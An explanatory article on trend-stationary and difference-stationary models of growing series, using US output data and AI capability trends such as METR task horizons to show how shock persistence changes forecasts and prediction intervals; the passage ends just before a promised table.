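# Trend-Stationary and Difference-Stationary Models of Technology and Economic Series

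## The two models and what each says about a shock

Trend-stationary and difference-stationary models describe series that grow or shrink along a trend, such as a country's output, the price of solar panels or the computing power used to train AI systems. In a trend-stationary model, the trend is a fixed line, and the effect of an unusually good or bad year fades as the series returns to that line. In a difference-stationary model, part or all of the effect is permanent, and later growth starts from the new level. The distinction became central to macroeconomics after the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested long American data series in 1982, but it matters to anyone who forecasts by extending a trend.

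Many people now extrapolate from trends in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how organisations such as the research group Epoch AI and the evaluator METR track training compute, benchmark results and algorithmic efficiency, and extrapolate from them. One of METR's measures is the task horizon, the human working time of tasks that an AI model completes with a given success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The main result of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) is an exponential curve with an R² of at least 0.96, meaning that the curve accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the data. This very good fit to past data doesn't settle what would happen after a new system landed well above the curve. Later systems might fall back towards the old curve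 or carry on from the higher point.

### Growth in logarithms

Both models are easiest to state for a series in logarithms. A quantity that doubles every six months goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and curves upwards ever more steeply on an ordinary chart. Its logarithm to base 2, which is the number of doublings, goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, a straight line. The logarithm of any series that grows at a steady percentage rate is also a straight line, and the choice of base only changes the units. Economists mostly use natural logarithms, where a rise of 0.01 in the logarithm is very nearly a 1% rise in the series.

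Logarithms also treat rises and falls evenly. In Econbrowser's *Use of logarithms in economics*, the economist James Hamilton points out that a $100 portfolio that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends at $75, whereas one that gains 0.5 in log terms and then loses 0.5 returns to $100. His chart of American share prices since 1871 looks flat for the first century and wildly unstable in the most recent decade when plotted in dollars, but in logs the recent swings look modest beside those of the 1930s. Logs suit the simple versions of both models because these assume that surprises have the same typical size throughout, which is far more plausible for percentage changes than for dollar changes.

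A well-known case is Moore's law, originally a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write a generalised version for the cost of any technology as p(t) = p(0)e^(μt), where μ is the exponential rate of change and is negative when the cost is falling. Taking logs gives y(t) = y(0) + μt, where y(t) = ln p(t), which is a line with slope μ. No real series follows such a line exactly, so the formula needs an error term, and the two models differ in how that term behaves.

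### Shocks and stationary series

A shock is the part of a period's movement that the model could not have predicted. If a model predicts two doublings in a year and the series grows by three, the shock is one doubling. Because the shock depends on the prediction, two models can imply different shocks for the same data.

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, formally define a stationary series as one whose distribution stays the same over time and, by convention, has finite variance. Successive values may still resemble one another. For example, the gap between today's temperature and the seasonal norm can be stationary even though warm days tend to follow warm days, as long as this tendency is the same every year.

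A growing series is not stationary, because its average level keeps rising. If subtracting a fixed trend line leaves stationary deviations, the series is trend-stationary. If no fixed line does this, but differencing (taking the change from each period to the next) produces a stationary series, the original series is difference-stationary.

### The two equations

With y(t) for the logarithm of the series in period t, the trend-stationary model is

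y(t) = a + bt + u(t).

Here a is the starting level of the line, b is its slope, and u(t) is a stationary deviation that averages zero. In the simplest version, each period's deviation is a new shock, unrelated to the one before. In other versions, a deviation takes several periods to fade.

The simplest difference-stationary model is the random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t),

in which each value is the last value plus a constant b plus a new shock e(t). The constant is the drift, the average change per period. More general difference-stationary models allow the changes to be related to one another, as long as they remain stationary.

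At first sight the random walk contains no trend line at all, since neither a nor t appears in it. Applying the equation repeatedly brings one out. Starting from y(0):

y(1) = y(0) + b + e(1)

y(2) = y(1) + b + e(2) = y(0) + 2b + e(1) + e(2)

y(3) = y(2) + b + e(3) = y(0) + 3b + e(1) + e(2) + e(3)

and so, for any period t,

y(t) = y(0) + bt + [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)].

The first two terms are the line from the trend-stationary model, with y(0) in place of a, so only the last term differs. Farmer and Lafond explain for Moore's law that the value in the regression version depends only on the slope and the current noise, whereas in the random walk it depends on the sum of all the shocks so far. A shock from period 1 is still in the sum at full size in period 50. Stock and Watson describe this in terms of growth, saying that a random change in the trend in one quarter becomes a new base for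 growth in the next.

### One shock followed for five years

A hypothetical series shows the difference. It starts at 1 and normally doubles twice a year, so in base-2 logs a = 0 and b = 2. Its only shock, in year two, raises it by one doubling. In the trend-stationary version, the deviation lasts only one year.

| Year | Trend line, in doublings | Trend-stationary, in doublings (value) | Random walk with drift, in doublings (value) |
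|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 1 | 2 | 2 (4) | 2 (4) |
| 2 | 4 | 5 (32) | 5 (32) |
| 3 | 6 | 6 (64) | 7 (128) |
| 4 | 8 | 8 (256) | 9 (512) |
| 5 | 10 | 10 (1,024) | 11 (2,048) |

The paths are identical through year two. In year three the trend-stationary value is 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, because its equation does not include the previous year's value. The random walk adds the usual two doublings to the previous year's value, giving 5 + 2 = 7. It then stays one doubling above the original line, because its equation has no term that would return it there.

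In year three of the trend-stationary path, the series grows by only one doubling, half its normal pace, but no shock has occurred. The series is returning to its trend, and anyone who knew the model and the year-two value would have expected exactly this slowdown. An analyst who believed in the random walk would have expected two doublings and would record a negative shock of one doubling.

At two doublings a year, a lasting shock of one extra doubling equals half a year's growth. The trend-stationary series reaches 1,024 in year five. If growth is even within the year, the random walk reaches it halfway between years four and five, and it reaches every later threshold half a year early too.

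A deviation can also fade gradually. If half of it survives each year, the path from year two is 5, 6.5, 8.25 and 10.125, and by year five the series is about 9% above its line. The series is still trend-stationary because the gap shrinks towards zero.

### The meaning of "unit root"

All three of these paths come from one small equation. Let d(t) be the distance of the series from its line, and suppose that

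d(t) = φd(t−1) + e(t).

The coefficient φ is the share of last period's deviation that carries over into this one. With φ = 0 the deviation vanishes after one period, as in the table's trend-stationary column. With φ = 0.5 it halves each period. With φ = 1 all of it carries over, so a shock never fades and the result is the random walk. After k periods, a fraction φ^k of a shock remains. For any φ between zero and one, this fraction shrinks towards zero, though slowly when φ is close to one.

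The term "unit root" refers to that value of one. Choi, in *Almost All about Unit Roots*, derives it from the characteristic equation of the process, which here is 1 − φx = 0. The root, x = 1/φ, equals one exactly when φ does. A coefficient of minus one also counts as a unit root, but economists seldom use it. In the random walk equation, the one appears directly as the coefficient on the previous value, y(t−1). Choi also notes that with a coefficient of one, the series has no tendency to return to its mean, and the expected time between crossings of the mean is infinite.

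### Two common confusions

Both models have a trend, unless the random walk has zero drift, in which case only the trend-stationary model has one. Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, split any series into a deterministic trend, usually a straight line, and the noise around it, and the unit root hypothesis concerns only the noise.

*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a teaching note, compares a simulated trend-stationary series with a simulated random walk, each with 100 observations. Both have a slope of one and draw their shocks from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of two. The trend-stationary series often crosses its trend line, while the random walk stays on one side for long stretches. The difference is visible here partly because there are 100 points and the trend-stationary deviations last only one period. Short series with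 slowly fading deviations are much harder to judge by eye.

The two models can fit the same series with nearly the same growth rate. The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both to the annual number of international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010, without taking logs. The trend-stationary model has a slope of 0.171 million visitors a year, and the difference-stationary model has a drift of 0.173 million. Someone who wanted only the average growth over those 30 years could use either, but the forecasts differ, notably in how uncertain they are.

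Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, distinguish the two models by how much a shock today should change the best forecast for the infinitely distant future. If that forecast doesn't change, the series is trend-stationary. If it changes by any amount, the series is difference-stationary. In a random walk, the forecast moves by the full amount of the shock, while in other difference-stationary models it moves by only part of that amount.

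### Why the choice matters for forecasts

A forecaster at the end of year two in the invented series has just seen the extra doubling and wants a value for year five. Under the trend-stationary model with one-year deviations, the forecast is the height of the line in that year, a + 5b = 10 doublings, regardless of the current value of the series. Under the random walk, the forecast is the latest value plus three years of drift, 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 doublings. The forecasts differ by one doubling, a factor of two, even though both use the same history and growth rate.

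The two models' forecasts can also differ widely for real series. The lecture slides *Eco 4306 Economic and Business Forecasting* compare them on American output after the recession of 2008–09. In a trend-stationary forecast the effects of the recession fade over time, while a difference-stationary forecast carries the loss forward. From 2010 to early 2017, the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss, was about 1,649 billion dollars (at 2009 prices) for the trend-stationary model and 905 billion for the difference-stationary one. This is one episode, and a forecast that starts just after a deep recession is an unusually hard test for a model that predicts recovery. The slides also offer a competing explanation, that output might have been trend-stationary around a line that shifted. Such a structural break, a lasting one-off change in a trend's level or slope, would leave output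 below the old line just as a permanent shock would.

An older example supports the same conclusion. Stock and Watson fitted one straight line to American output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to the 1980s. If the trend had been a single unchanging line, the two forecasts should have been similar and moderately accurate. They were not close to each other or to actual output, which fell outside the margins of error implied by the fixed-line model.

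A forecaster of any growing series needs to know how much of a surprise lasts, as well as how fast the series grows. In AI, this affects when forecasters should expect milestones. Suppose capability normally doubles twice a year and a new system arrives one doubling ahead of the trend. A forecaster who treats the shock as permanent should expect every later milestone half a year earlier, while one who expects it to fade should leave the dates of distant milestones unchanged.

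## Cases between the two models

The effect of a shock can last for decades before fading completely, or part of it can fade while the rest is permanent. For many series, asking how much of a shock lasts, and for how long, is therefore more useful than asking which of the two models is true.

### Slow return to a trend

When a share φ of each deviation survives into the next period (many papers write ρ instead), the half-life is the number of periods in which a deviation shrinks by half. Solving φ^k = 0.5 for k gives

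half-life = ln 0.5 / ln φ.

| φ | Half-life, in periods | Share left after 10 periods | Share left after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 82% | 36% |
| 1 | none | 100% | 100% |

The half-life in years depends on the length of a period. With φ = 0.98, it is 34 years in annual data but under nine years in quarterly data.

Over ten years of annual data, the models with φ = 0.98 and φ = 1 are nearly the same. The pull towards the trend line is also tiny compared with the new shocks. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − φ²), which is about 5 when φ = 0.98. A series 5 units from the line moves back by 2% of that distance in a year, or 0.1, while a typical new shock is ten times as large. When φ = 0.5, a typical deviation is only 1.15, and the series moves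 halfway back to the line in one year, which is much easier to see.

Whether a coefficient counts as close to one depends on the length of the record. Chevillon (2004), in *‘Weak’ trends for inference and forecasting in finite samples*, writes the coefficient φ as e^(c/T), where T is the number of observations. The share of a shock that remains after T periods is e^c. For φ = 0.98, this share is 60% with 25 observations and less than 0.01% with 500, so an analyst with the short record could easily mistake the series for a random walk.

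Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and treat a random walk as trend-stationary. Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, describe fitting a straight line to a random walk and then estimating φ from the deviations. The true value is 1, but in simulations with 100 observations the median estimate was 0.91. With quarterly data, an estimate of 0.91 implies that a shock has a half-life of under two years and that only 2% of it remains after ten years. The error arises because the fitted line passes through the middle of the data wherever the random walk has gone, so the series appears to keep returning to the line.

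### A family that joins the two models

Slow return is one kind of middle case. In another, part of a shock disappears quickly and the rest never does. A small extension of the random walk covers this case and both of the simple models:

change(t) = b + v(t) + θv(t−1).

Here v(t) is the new shock, b is the drift, and θ is the fraction of last period's shock that carries over into this period's change. Economists call this the IMA(1,1) or ARIMA(0,1,1) model, and Farmer and Lafond use it for technology costs.

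A single shock of size one raises the level by 1 immediately and by another θ in the next period, then causes no further changes. The long-run response, meaning the shock's total lasting effect on the level, is therefore 1 + θ.

| θ | Effect on the level at once | Effect from the next period on | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | trend-stationary, independent deviations |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | half of each shock lasts |
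| 0 | 1 | 1 | random walk with drift |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | shocks grow before they settle |

Adding up the changes from period 1 to period t confirms the two named cases:

y(t) = y(0) + θv(0) + bt + (1 + θ)[v(1) + … + v(t−1)] + v(t).

With θ = 0, the model is the random walk. With θ = −1, the bracket drops out, so y(t) = [y(0) − v(0)] + bt + v(t), which is a fixed line plus a deviation that lasts one period.

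A positive θ describes a series in which an unexpected rise tends to be followed by a further rise. Stock and Watson fitted the model to the logarithm of American gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output, for 1947 to 1985. They estimated a drift of 0.008, or 0.8% a quarter, and a θ of 0.3. If output is 1% higher than expected, a forecaster using this model should expect an additional 0.3% rise the next quarter, and output 1.3% above the earlier forecast from then on. In the standard decomposition of such a model, the trend has jumped by 1.3% and output is temporarily 0.3% below it.

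A model of changes does not have to assume that shocks last, which answers one objection to differencing a series. Campbell and Mankiw point out that the long-run response in such a model can be large, small or zero. In this family, a θ of −0.95 gives a series with a unit root in which only 5% of a shock lasts. For most forecasts this is almost the same as a series with no unit root, so the size of the long-run response is more informative than whether it is exactly zero.

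### A random walk observed with noise

Values of θ between −1 and 0 can arise even when every real shock is fully permanent. Suppose the true level is a random walk with drift, whose shocks w(t) have variance q, but each recorded value includes a separate error n(t) with variance r. This is measurement noise, which does not carry over into later values. The recorded change is

b + w(t) + n(t) − n(t−1).

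An error that makes one value too high raises the change into that period and lowers the next change by the same amount. The recorded changes therefore have variance q + 2r, and neighbouring changes have covariance −r. In the θ model, if the shock has variance s², these two quantities are (1 + θ²)s² and θs². Matching the ratios gives the formula in a footnote of Stock and Watson's article:

θ/(1 + θ²) = −r/(q + 2r).

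If the noise variance is twice the permanent variance, the right-hand side is −0.4 and θ is −0.5. The other solution, −2, implies the same variance and covariance, so economists by convention use the one between −1 and 1. When the two variances are equal, θ is about −0.38, and when the noise variance is six times the permanent variance, θ is about −0.67. θ approaches 0 as the noise vanishes and −1 as the permanent shocks vanish.

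Here, a long-run response of 0.5 reflects a mixture of real movements, which last in full, and recording errors, which disappear. A forecaster who sees only the recorded value can't tell them apart and should change the long-run forecast by half of any surprise. Better measurement would raise the response without changing the underlying process.

Noise can make permanent shocks look temporary, especially in short records. Chevillon explains that when θ is negative, regressing each value on the previous one tends to underestimate the coefficient on the previous value and overestimate the constant. The constant should represent drift, but it is instead estimated as a level to which the series seems to return.

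### Unevenly spaced data

The θ model assumes one observation per period, but many records have gaps, and METR's task horizons arrive only when developers release new models. The noise version extends easily to this case. Over a gap of g periods, g permanent shocks accumulate, but the recorded change still contains only two errors, one at each end. Its variance is therefore

gq + 2r.

An analyst can subtract the expected drift from the change across each gap, square the remainder and plot the squares against the gap's length, g. The slope of a line fitted to the points estimates q, and its height at g = 0 estimates 2r. *Multivariate Estimates of the Permanent Components of GNP and Stock Prices* (Cochrane and Sbordone, 1988) uses the same idea for evenly spaced data. The variance of changes over k periods grows in proportion to k in a random walk, but in a stationary series it levels off at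 twice the variance of the series.

Six invented changes add up to 3.2 doublings over 32 months, so the estimated drift is 0.1 doublings a month.

| Gap, in months | Recorded change | Expected from drift | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
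| 9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The average squared changes are 0.05 over one month, 0.10 over six and 0.13 over nine. These lie on the line 0.04 + 0.01g, where g is the gap in months, so the monthly permanent variance q is 0.01 and the noise variance r is 0.02. With monthly data, these values would mean a θ of −0.5. Permanent shocks make up a fifth of the variance of a one-month change (0.01 of 0.05), but more than two-thirds over nine months (0.09 of 0.13). A surprise after a long gap should therefore get more weight in a forecast than an equal surprise after a short one.

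Real data will not fall so neatly on a line. If the shocks are normally distributed, the standard deviation of a single squared change is about 1.4 times its average, so a handful of changes gives only a rough slope. The rule also assumes that each observation's noise affects only that observation. If deviations from a fixed line fade slowly, the plot climbs at first and then levels off, reaching half its final height at a gap of one half-life. An analyst whose longest gap is much shorter than this would see a steady climb and infer a random walk. For evenly spaced data from the θ family, the line's height at zero is −2θs². This height is negative when θ is positive, which means that shocks grow before they settle. Noise alone cannot make it negative.

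### Persistence in American output

In the 1980s, economists estimated how far a 1% surprise in American output would eventually move its level, and their estimates ranged from well over 1% to nearly zero. Campbell and Mankiw fitted 16 models to the growth of quarterly GNP from 1947 to 1985, using up to three past growth rates and up to three past shocks. In one of the simplest, each quarter's growth carries over 0.363 of the previous quarter's departure from average, so a 1% surprise eventually moves GNP by 1 + 0.363 + 0.363² + …, or about 1.57%.

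Twelve of the models gave long-run responses between 1.3 and 1.9. The simplest was a pure random walk, with a response of exactly one. In the other three, the effect eventually died away, but so slowly that 40% to 60% of a shock remained after five years. The standard errors on those five-year figures were above 2, so they were compatible with almost any answer. Campbell and Mankiw concluded that shocks to output are largely permanent, though they accepted that the data could not rule out a return to trend after twenty years.

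Cochrane (1988), in *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?*, took a different approach and looked directly at changes over long spans. His variance ratio is

V(k) = variance of k-period changes / (k × variance of one-period changes).

The variance ratio equals one at every k for a random walk and falls towards zero for a trend-stationary series. For a random walk plus noise, it approaches a value between zero and one. With the invented variances above, it is 14/50 = 0.28 at ten periods and approaches 0.2 as k grows. The square root of this limit, 0.45, is a little below the long-run response of 0.5, and Campbell and Mankiw show that the square root can never exceed the response. Cochrane found that GNP reverts considerably towards trend, which simpler models had missed.

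Part of the disagreement came from the data. Cochrane used annual figures going back to 1869. Campbell and Mankiw also found low persistence when they calculated the ratio V for annual GNP from 1869 to 1984, with values of 0.59 at ten years and 0.30 at twenty. Estimates of the ratio are biased downwards in short records, but for a random walk of this length they would still average about 0.83 at twenty years. In the postwar quarterly data, the ratio at 40 quarters was 0.88, against an average of about 0.74 for a random walk of that length. The method alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, since the same ratio gave low persistence in the long annual data and high persistence in the postwar data.

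The early figures are also weaker evidence than the length of the series suggests. Stock and Watson (1986), in *Does GNP Have a Unit Root?*, found signs of a unit root after the First World War but not before it. They warned that the earlier result might be an artefact, because statisticians had interpolated the annual figures from manufacturing censuses taken every ten years until 1899 and every five years until 1914. Cogley (1990), in *International Evidence on the Size of the Random Walk in Output*, calculated variance ratios for nine countries from 1871 to 1985 and found the stable long-term growth that Cochrane had reported only in the United States.

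The rest of the disagreement was about what a small model can show about the long run. Cochrane objected that the usual methods choose a model for how well it forecasts one step ahead, and such a model can be badly wrong about the long run. Christiano and Eichenbaum later showed how this can happen. They generated 20,000 observations from a trend-stationary model fitted to GNP, in which the true long-run response is zero. They then fitted a slightly smaller model, one that Campbell and Mankiw had emphasised, to these observations and got a long-run response of 1.53. The smaller model had too few coefficients to match both the quarterly pattern and the slow return to trend. Because the return is so weak in any one quarter, estimates that matched the quarterly pattern but missed the return fitted the data better.

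This strongly supports Cochrane's warning, but his ratio is unreliable in short samples. Cochrane and Sbordone recommend values of k of around 20 or 30 years, long enough to smooth out business cycles, and concede that the data contain few separate spans of that length. The postwar sample has room for one span of 30 years, or almost two of 20. In Christiano and Eichenbaum's simulations of the trend-stationary model, the average estimated ratio stayed well above zero even at 75 quarters, although its true long-run value was zero. The postwar ratios therefore don't show that output was as persistent as a random walk, and the low ratios in the long sample depend heavily on the early data.

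Assumptions made before looking at the data can also determine how persistent shocks appear to be. Stock and Watson's 1988 comparison includes a model that treats output as a random walk plus a temporary part and assumes that the shocks to the two are unrelated. Its long-run response is 0.6, while the low-order models of growth in the same comparison give 1.3 to 1.6. If the two kinds of shock are unrelated, a surprise in output is probably a mixture of both, so only part of it should last, as with measurement noise.

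A second series can help separate permanent shocks from temporary ones. Cochrane (1994), in *Permanent and Transitory Components of GNP and Stock Prices*, examined consumption alongside output, reasoning that people spend more when they expect a rise in income to last. Shocks to GNP that left consumption unchanged were almost entirely temporary. He now considers this better evidence on persistence than his variance ratio. The result also means that a single estimate of output's long-run response averages over very different kinds of shocks.

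### A drift that itself wanders

In every model so far, the average growth rate b is fixed. It might instead take a small random step each period:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b(t) + e(t), with b(t) = b(t−1) + z(t).

A shock to the drift then adds to every later change. If a series that doubles twice a year speeds up to 2.2 doublings a year, it is 0.2 doublings ahead of its old path after one year and two doublings ahead after ten. The effect on the level keeps growing, so there is no finite long-run response.

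Forecast uncertainty grows accordingly. For a forecast h periods ahead, the next drift shock enters h times, the one after it h − 1 times, and so on. If e and z are independent, with variances σ² and τ², and the forecaster knows the current drift, the forecast error has variance

hσ² + τ²(1² + 2² + … + h²).

The sum of squares grows roughly as h³/3, so the second term dominates at long forecast horizons. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error when σ is 1 and τ is 0.1. The trend-stationary column is for independent deviations with a standard deviation of 1.

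| Periods ahead (h) | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift | Wandering drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 16.2 |

Such a series becomes stationary only after differencing twice, because the growth rate itself has a unit root. Stock and Watson mention research that favours such a model for some countries' output, but they judged that the US evidence pointed to growth with a stable average. A wandering drift would make a plot of squared changes against the gap bend upward, though the bend would be clear only in a long record. In the table's example, shocks to the drift cause 1% of the forecast error variance one period ahead and 85% forty periods ahead.

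## How forecast uncertainty grows under each model

A forecast of a growing series usually consists of a central value and a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. If forecast errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error on either side of the central value. Trend-stationary and difference-stationary models imply very different standard deviations, and the size of the difference depends on the forecast horizon, h, the number of periods ahead being forecast.

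### When the growth rate is known

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the model and its coefficients exactly, so that only future shocks are uncertain. The last observation is from period T. In the trend-stationary model with independent deviations, the forecast for period T + h is the height of the line, a + b(T + h). The actual value will be that height plus one deviation, so the forecast error is

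u(T + h).

Under the trend-stationary model, the forecast error has variance s_u², the variance of a single deviation from the trend, whether the forecast is for one year ahead or fifty. Deviations in the intervening years do not carry over to the forecast year.

In the random walk with drift, the forecast is the latest value plus h periods of drift, y(T) + bh. The actual value will also include every shock that arrives in the meantime, so the error is

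e(T + 1) + e(T + 2) + … + e(T + h).

The variances of independent shocks add up, so if each shock has variance s_e², the error of a forecast h periods ahead has variance hs_e² and standard deviation s_e√h. A forecast four times as far ahead therefore has a prediction interval twice as wide.

The teaching note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* derives both results. It adds that most economists consider the constant-width interval too optimistic because, in their experience, outcomes fall outside it much more than 5% of the time, especially at long horizons.

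The cases between the two models have formulas of their own. When a share φ of each deviation survives into the next period and each new shock has variance s², the error variance is

s²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)),

which climbs at first and then levels off at s²/(1 − φ²). In the θ model, where a fraction 1 + θ of each shock lasts, the shock in the forecast period counts in full and the h − 1 shocks before it count at their lasting size, which gives

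s²[1 + (h − 1)(1 + θ)²].

*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives an equivalent formula for exponential smoothing, a common method whose forecast is a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast. The next table shows the standard deviation of the forecast error when s is 1.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line, independent deviations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
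| Fixed line, φ = 0.98 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| θ = −0.5, half of each shock lasts | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Random walk with drift | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Ten periods ahead, forecasts of the series that returns slowly to its trend line are nearly as uncertain as forecasts of the random walk, and much more uncertain than forecasts of the series in which half of every shock is permanent. A slow return does little to narrow the forecast interval over horizons much shorter than the half-life of a deviation.

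Chatfield also warns that some forecasters multiply the one-period error variance by h whatever the model. This is correct only for a random walk. For the θ = −0.5 series, it would give a variance of 10 at ten periods instead of the correct 3.25.

### When the forecaster must estimate the growth rate

Nobody knows the slope of a real series exactly. If the estimate is wrong by 0.1 doublings a year, the forecast is off by 0.1 doublings after one year and by a whole doubling after ten. An error in the slope adds to the forecast error in proportion to the forecast horizon h, and to the variance in proportion to h².

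The natural estimate of the drift in a random walk is the average of the past changes. T observations give m = T − 1 changes, so this average has variance s_e²/m. Over h periods the resulting error is h times as large, with variance h²s_e²/m. Past shocks are unrelated to future ones, so the two variances add:

random walk: hs_e² + h²s_e²/m = hs_e²(1 + h/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. They are equal when h = m, meaning the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. Farmer and Lafond base their error formula for technology costs on the same drift estimate.

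For a line fitted by least squares, the error variance is

fitted line: s_u²[1 + 1/T + (h + (T − 1)/2)²/S], where S = T(T² − 1)/12.

Inside the bracket, the 1 represents the deviation from the line in the forecast period. The 1/T represents uncertainty about the line's height at the middle of the record. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the squared distance from the middle of the record to the forecast date, because an error in the slope tilts the line around that midpoint. S is the sum of the squared distances of the observation dates from the midpoint. It grows roughly with the cube of T, so the estimated slope of a trend-stationary series improves quickly as the record gets longer. The estimated drift of a random walk improves more slowly, because its variance is inversely proportional to the number of observed changes.

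Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when coefficients are estimated, the forecast variances of both models eventually grow with the square of the horizon. The textbook contrast, in which the variance is constant for the trend-stationary model and grows linearly for the difference-stationary model, therefore disappears at very long horizons.

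Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, confirmed the result but pointed out that it holds only if the length of the record stays fixed as the horizon grows without limit. If the record also lengthens, however slowly, the random walk's variance eventually becomes far larger than the line's. Even with a fixed record, the two variances grow at the same rate but don't become equal. The ratio of the random walk's variance to the line's tends to about T²/12 times s_e²/s_u², so with 100 observations and equal shock variances, the random walk's error variance ends up about 830 times as large.

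### Seven yearly observations

Short records behave rather differently. For example, a hypothetical series with seven yearly observations grows by 2 doublings a year, and its deviations from the trend line are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. As with measurement noise, each yearly change includes the difference between two deviations, so its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.71 doublings. An analyst who modelled the series as a random walk would take 0.71 doublings as the size of a typical shock.

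With T = 7, S is 28 and m is 6. Ten years ahead, the forecast error variance is 0.25 × (1 + 1/7 + 13²/28) = 1.79 for the fitted line and 10 × 0.5 × (1 + 10/6) = 13.3 for the random walk. The table gives the forecast standard deviations, in doublings.

| Years ahead | Line, known slope | Line, fitted | Random walk, known drift | Random walk, estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
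| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 2.24 | 3.65 |

When the analyst has to estimate the slope, next year's forecasts are about equally uncertain under the two models. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation for the random walk is 2.7 times that for the fitted line. In the original units, the 95% interval runs from about a sixth of the central forecast to six times it for the fitted line, and from about 1/140 to 140 times for the random walk. Chatfield notes that converting the ends of an interval back from logarithms preserves its probability. The converted central forecast is the median outcome rather than the mean.

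Error in estimating the slope accounts for well over half of the random walk's variance at ten years, and it raises the line's standard deviation from 0.50 to 1.34. Chatfield holds that such uncertainty can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, particularly at long horizons. The calculations for both models also treat the shock size as known. An analyst who had to estimate it from seven observations would replace 1.96 with about 2.57, widening both 95% intervals by nearly a third.

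The example favours the trend-stationary model because its data are independent deviations around a fixed line, as that model assumes. Neighbouring changes in the series have a correlation of −0.5, compared with zero in a random walk. The random walk interval is wide because the model treats some temporary movements as permanent.

### The cost of using the wrong model

Clements and Hendry calculated how a fitted line and a random walk model each perform on both trend-stationary and random walk data. They did this because any one series follows at most one of these processes, so comparing each model only on its own kind of data is of little help to a forecaster choosing between them.

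If a forecaster applies a random walk model to a trend-stationary series with a known growth rate, the forecast starts from the latest value, which contains the deviation u(T). The outcome contains a different deviation, u(T + h), so the error is u(T + h) − u(T), with variance 2s_u². The mean squared error is twice that of the correct model at every horizon. It does not grow with the horizon, although the forecaster using the random walk will expect it to.

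The opposite mistake is to forecast a random walk from a fixed line. Suppose the line has the correct slope and starts from the true initial value. By period T, the series has moved away from the line by the sum of T shocks, and the forecast does not correct for this gap. The error variance h periods ahead is then (T + h)s_e² instead of hs_e², so the mistake multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + T/h. This factor is very large when the record is long and the forecast horizon is short.

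A line fitted to the data forecasts better than one with the correct coefficients, because least squares pulls it towards the values the series has reached. The table applies Clements and Hendry's formulas to a record of 100 observations. Each entry is the wrong model's mean squared error divided by the right model's.

| Mistake | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk forecast of a trend-stationary series, known growth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
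| The same, estimated growth | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Line used for a random walk, known coefficients | 101 | 11 | 2 |
| The same, fitted line | 14 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

At very long horizons the last ratio settles at about 1.2, so a fitted line forecasts a random walk nearly as well as the correct model does. But the forecast uncertainty calculated from the line is still badly wrong.

Clements and Hendry used a simulation to measure how much a fitted trend line understates uncertainty about growth when the series is a random walk. Each simulated series had 100 observations, average growth of 2.5% per period and shocks with a standard deviation of 5%. Fitting a trend line gave a standard error for the growth rate of 0.043 percentage points, but across repeated simulations the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.51 points, about 12 times as much. A forecaster relying on the standard error from the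 fitted line would have put growth at 2.5%, plus or minus 0.08 points, when the margin should have been about 1 point.

The conventional formula is wrong because it assumes that the 100 deviations from the line are independent, but in a random walk each deviation carries over most of the previous one.

The reverse mistake made the reported standard error about 10 times too large, 0.71 points instead of 0.07. The average change equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes, so the deviations in between cancel out. The conventional formula treats the changes as independent, so it doesn't account for this cancellation.

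The same thing happens on a smaller scale with seven observations. In the next table, the first two rows use the trend-stationary series from the example. In the last two, the true series is a random walk with drift whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.71. Seven values of such a series typically scatter around their fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.55. This is close to the 0.5 in the trend-stationary example, so the scatter would not alert the analyst that the trend-stationary model is wrong.

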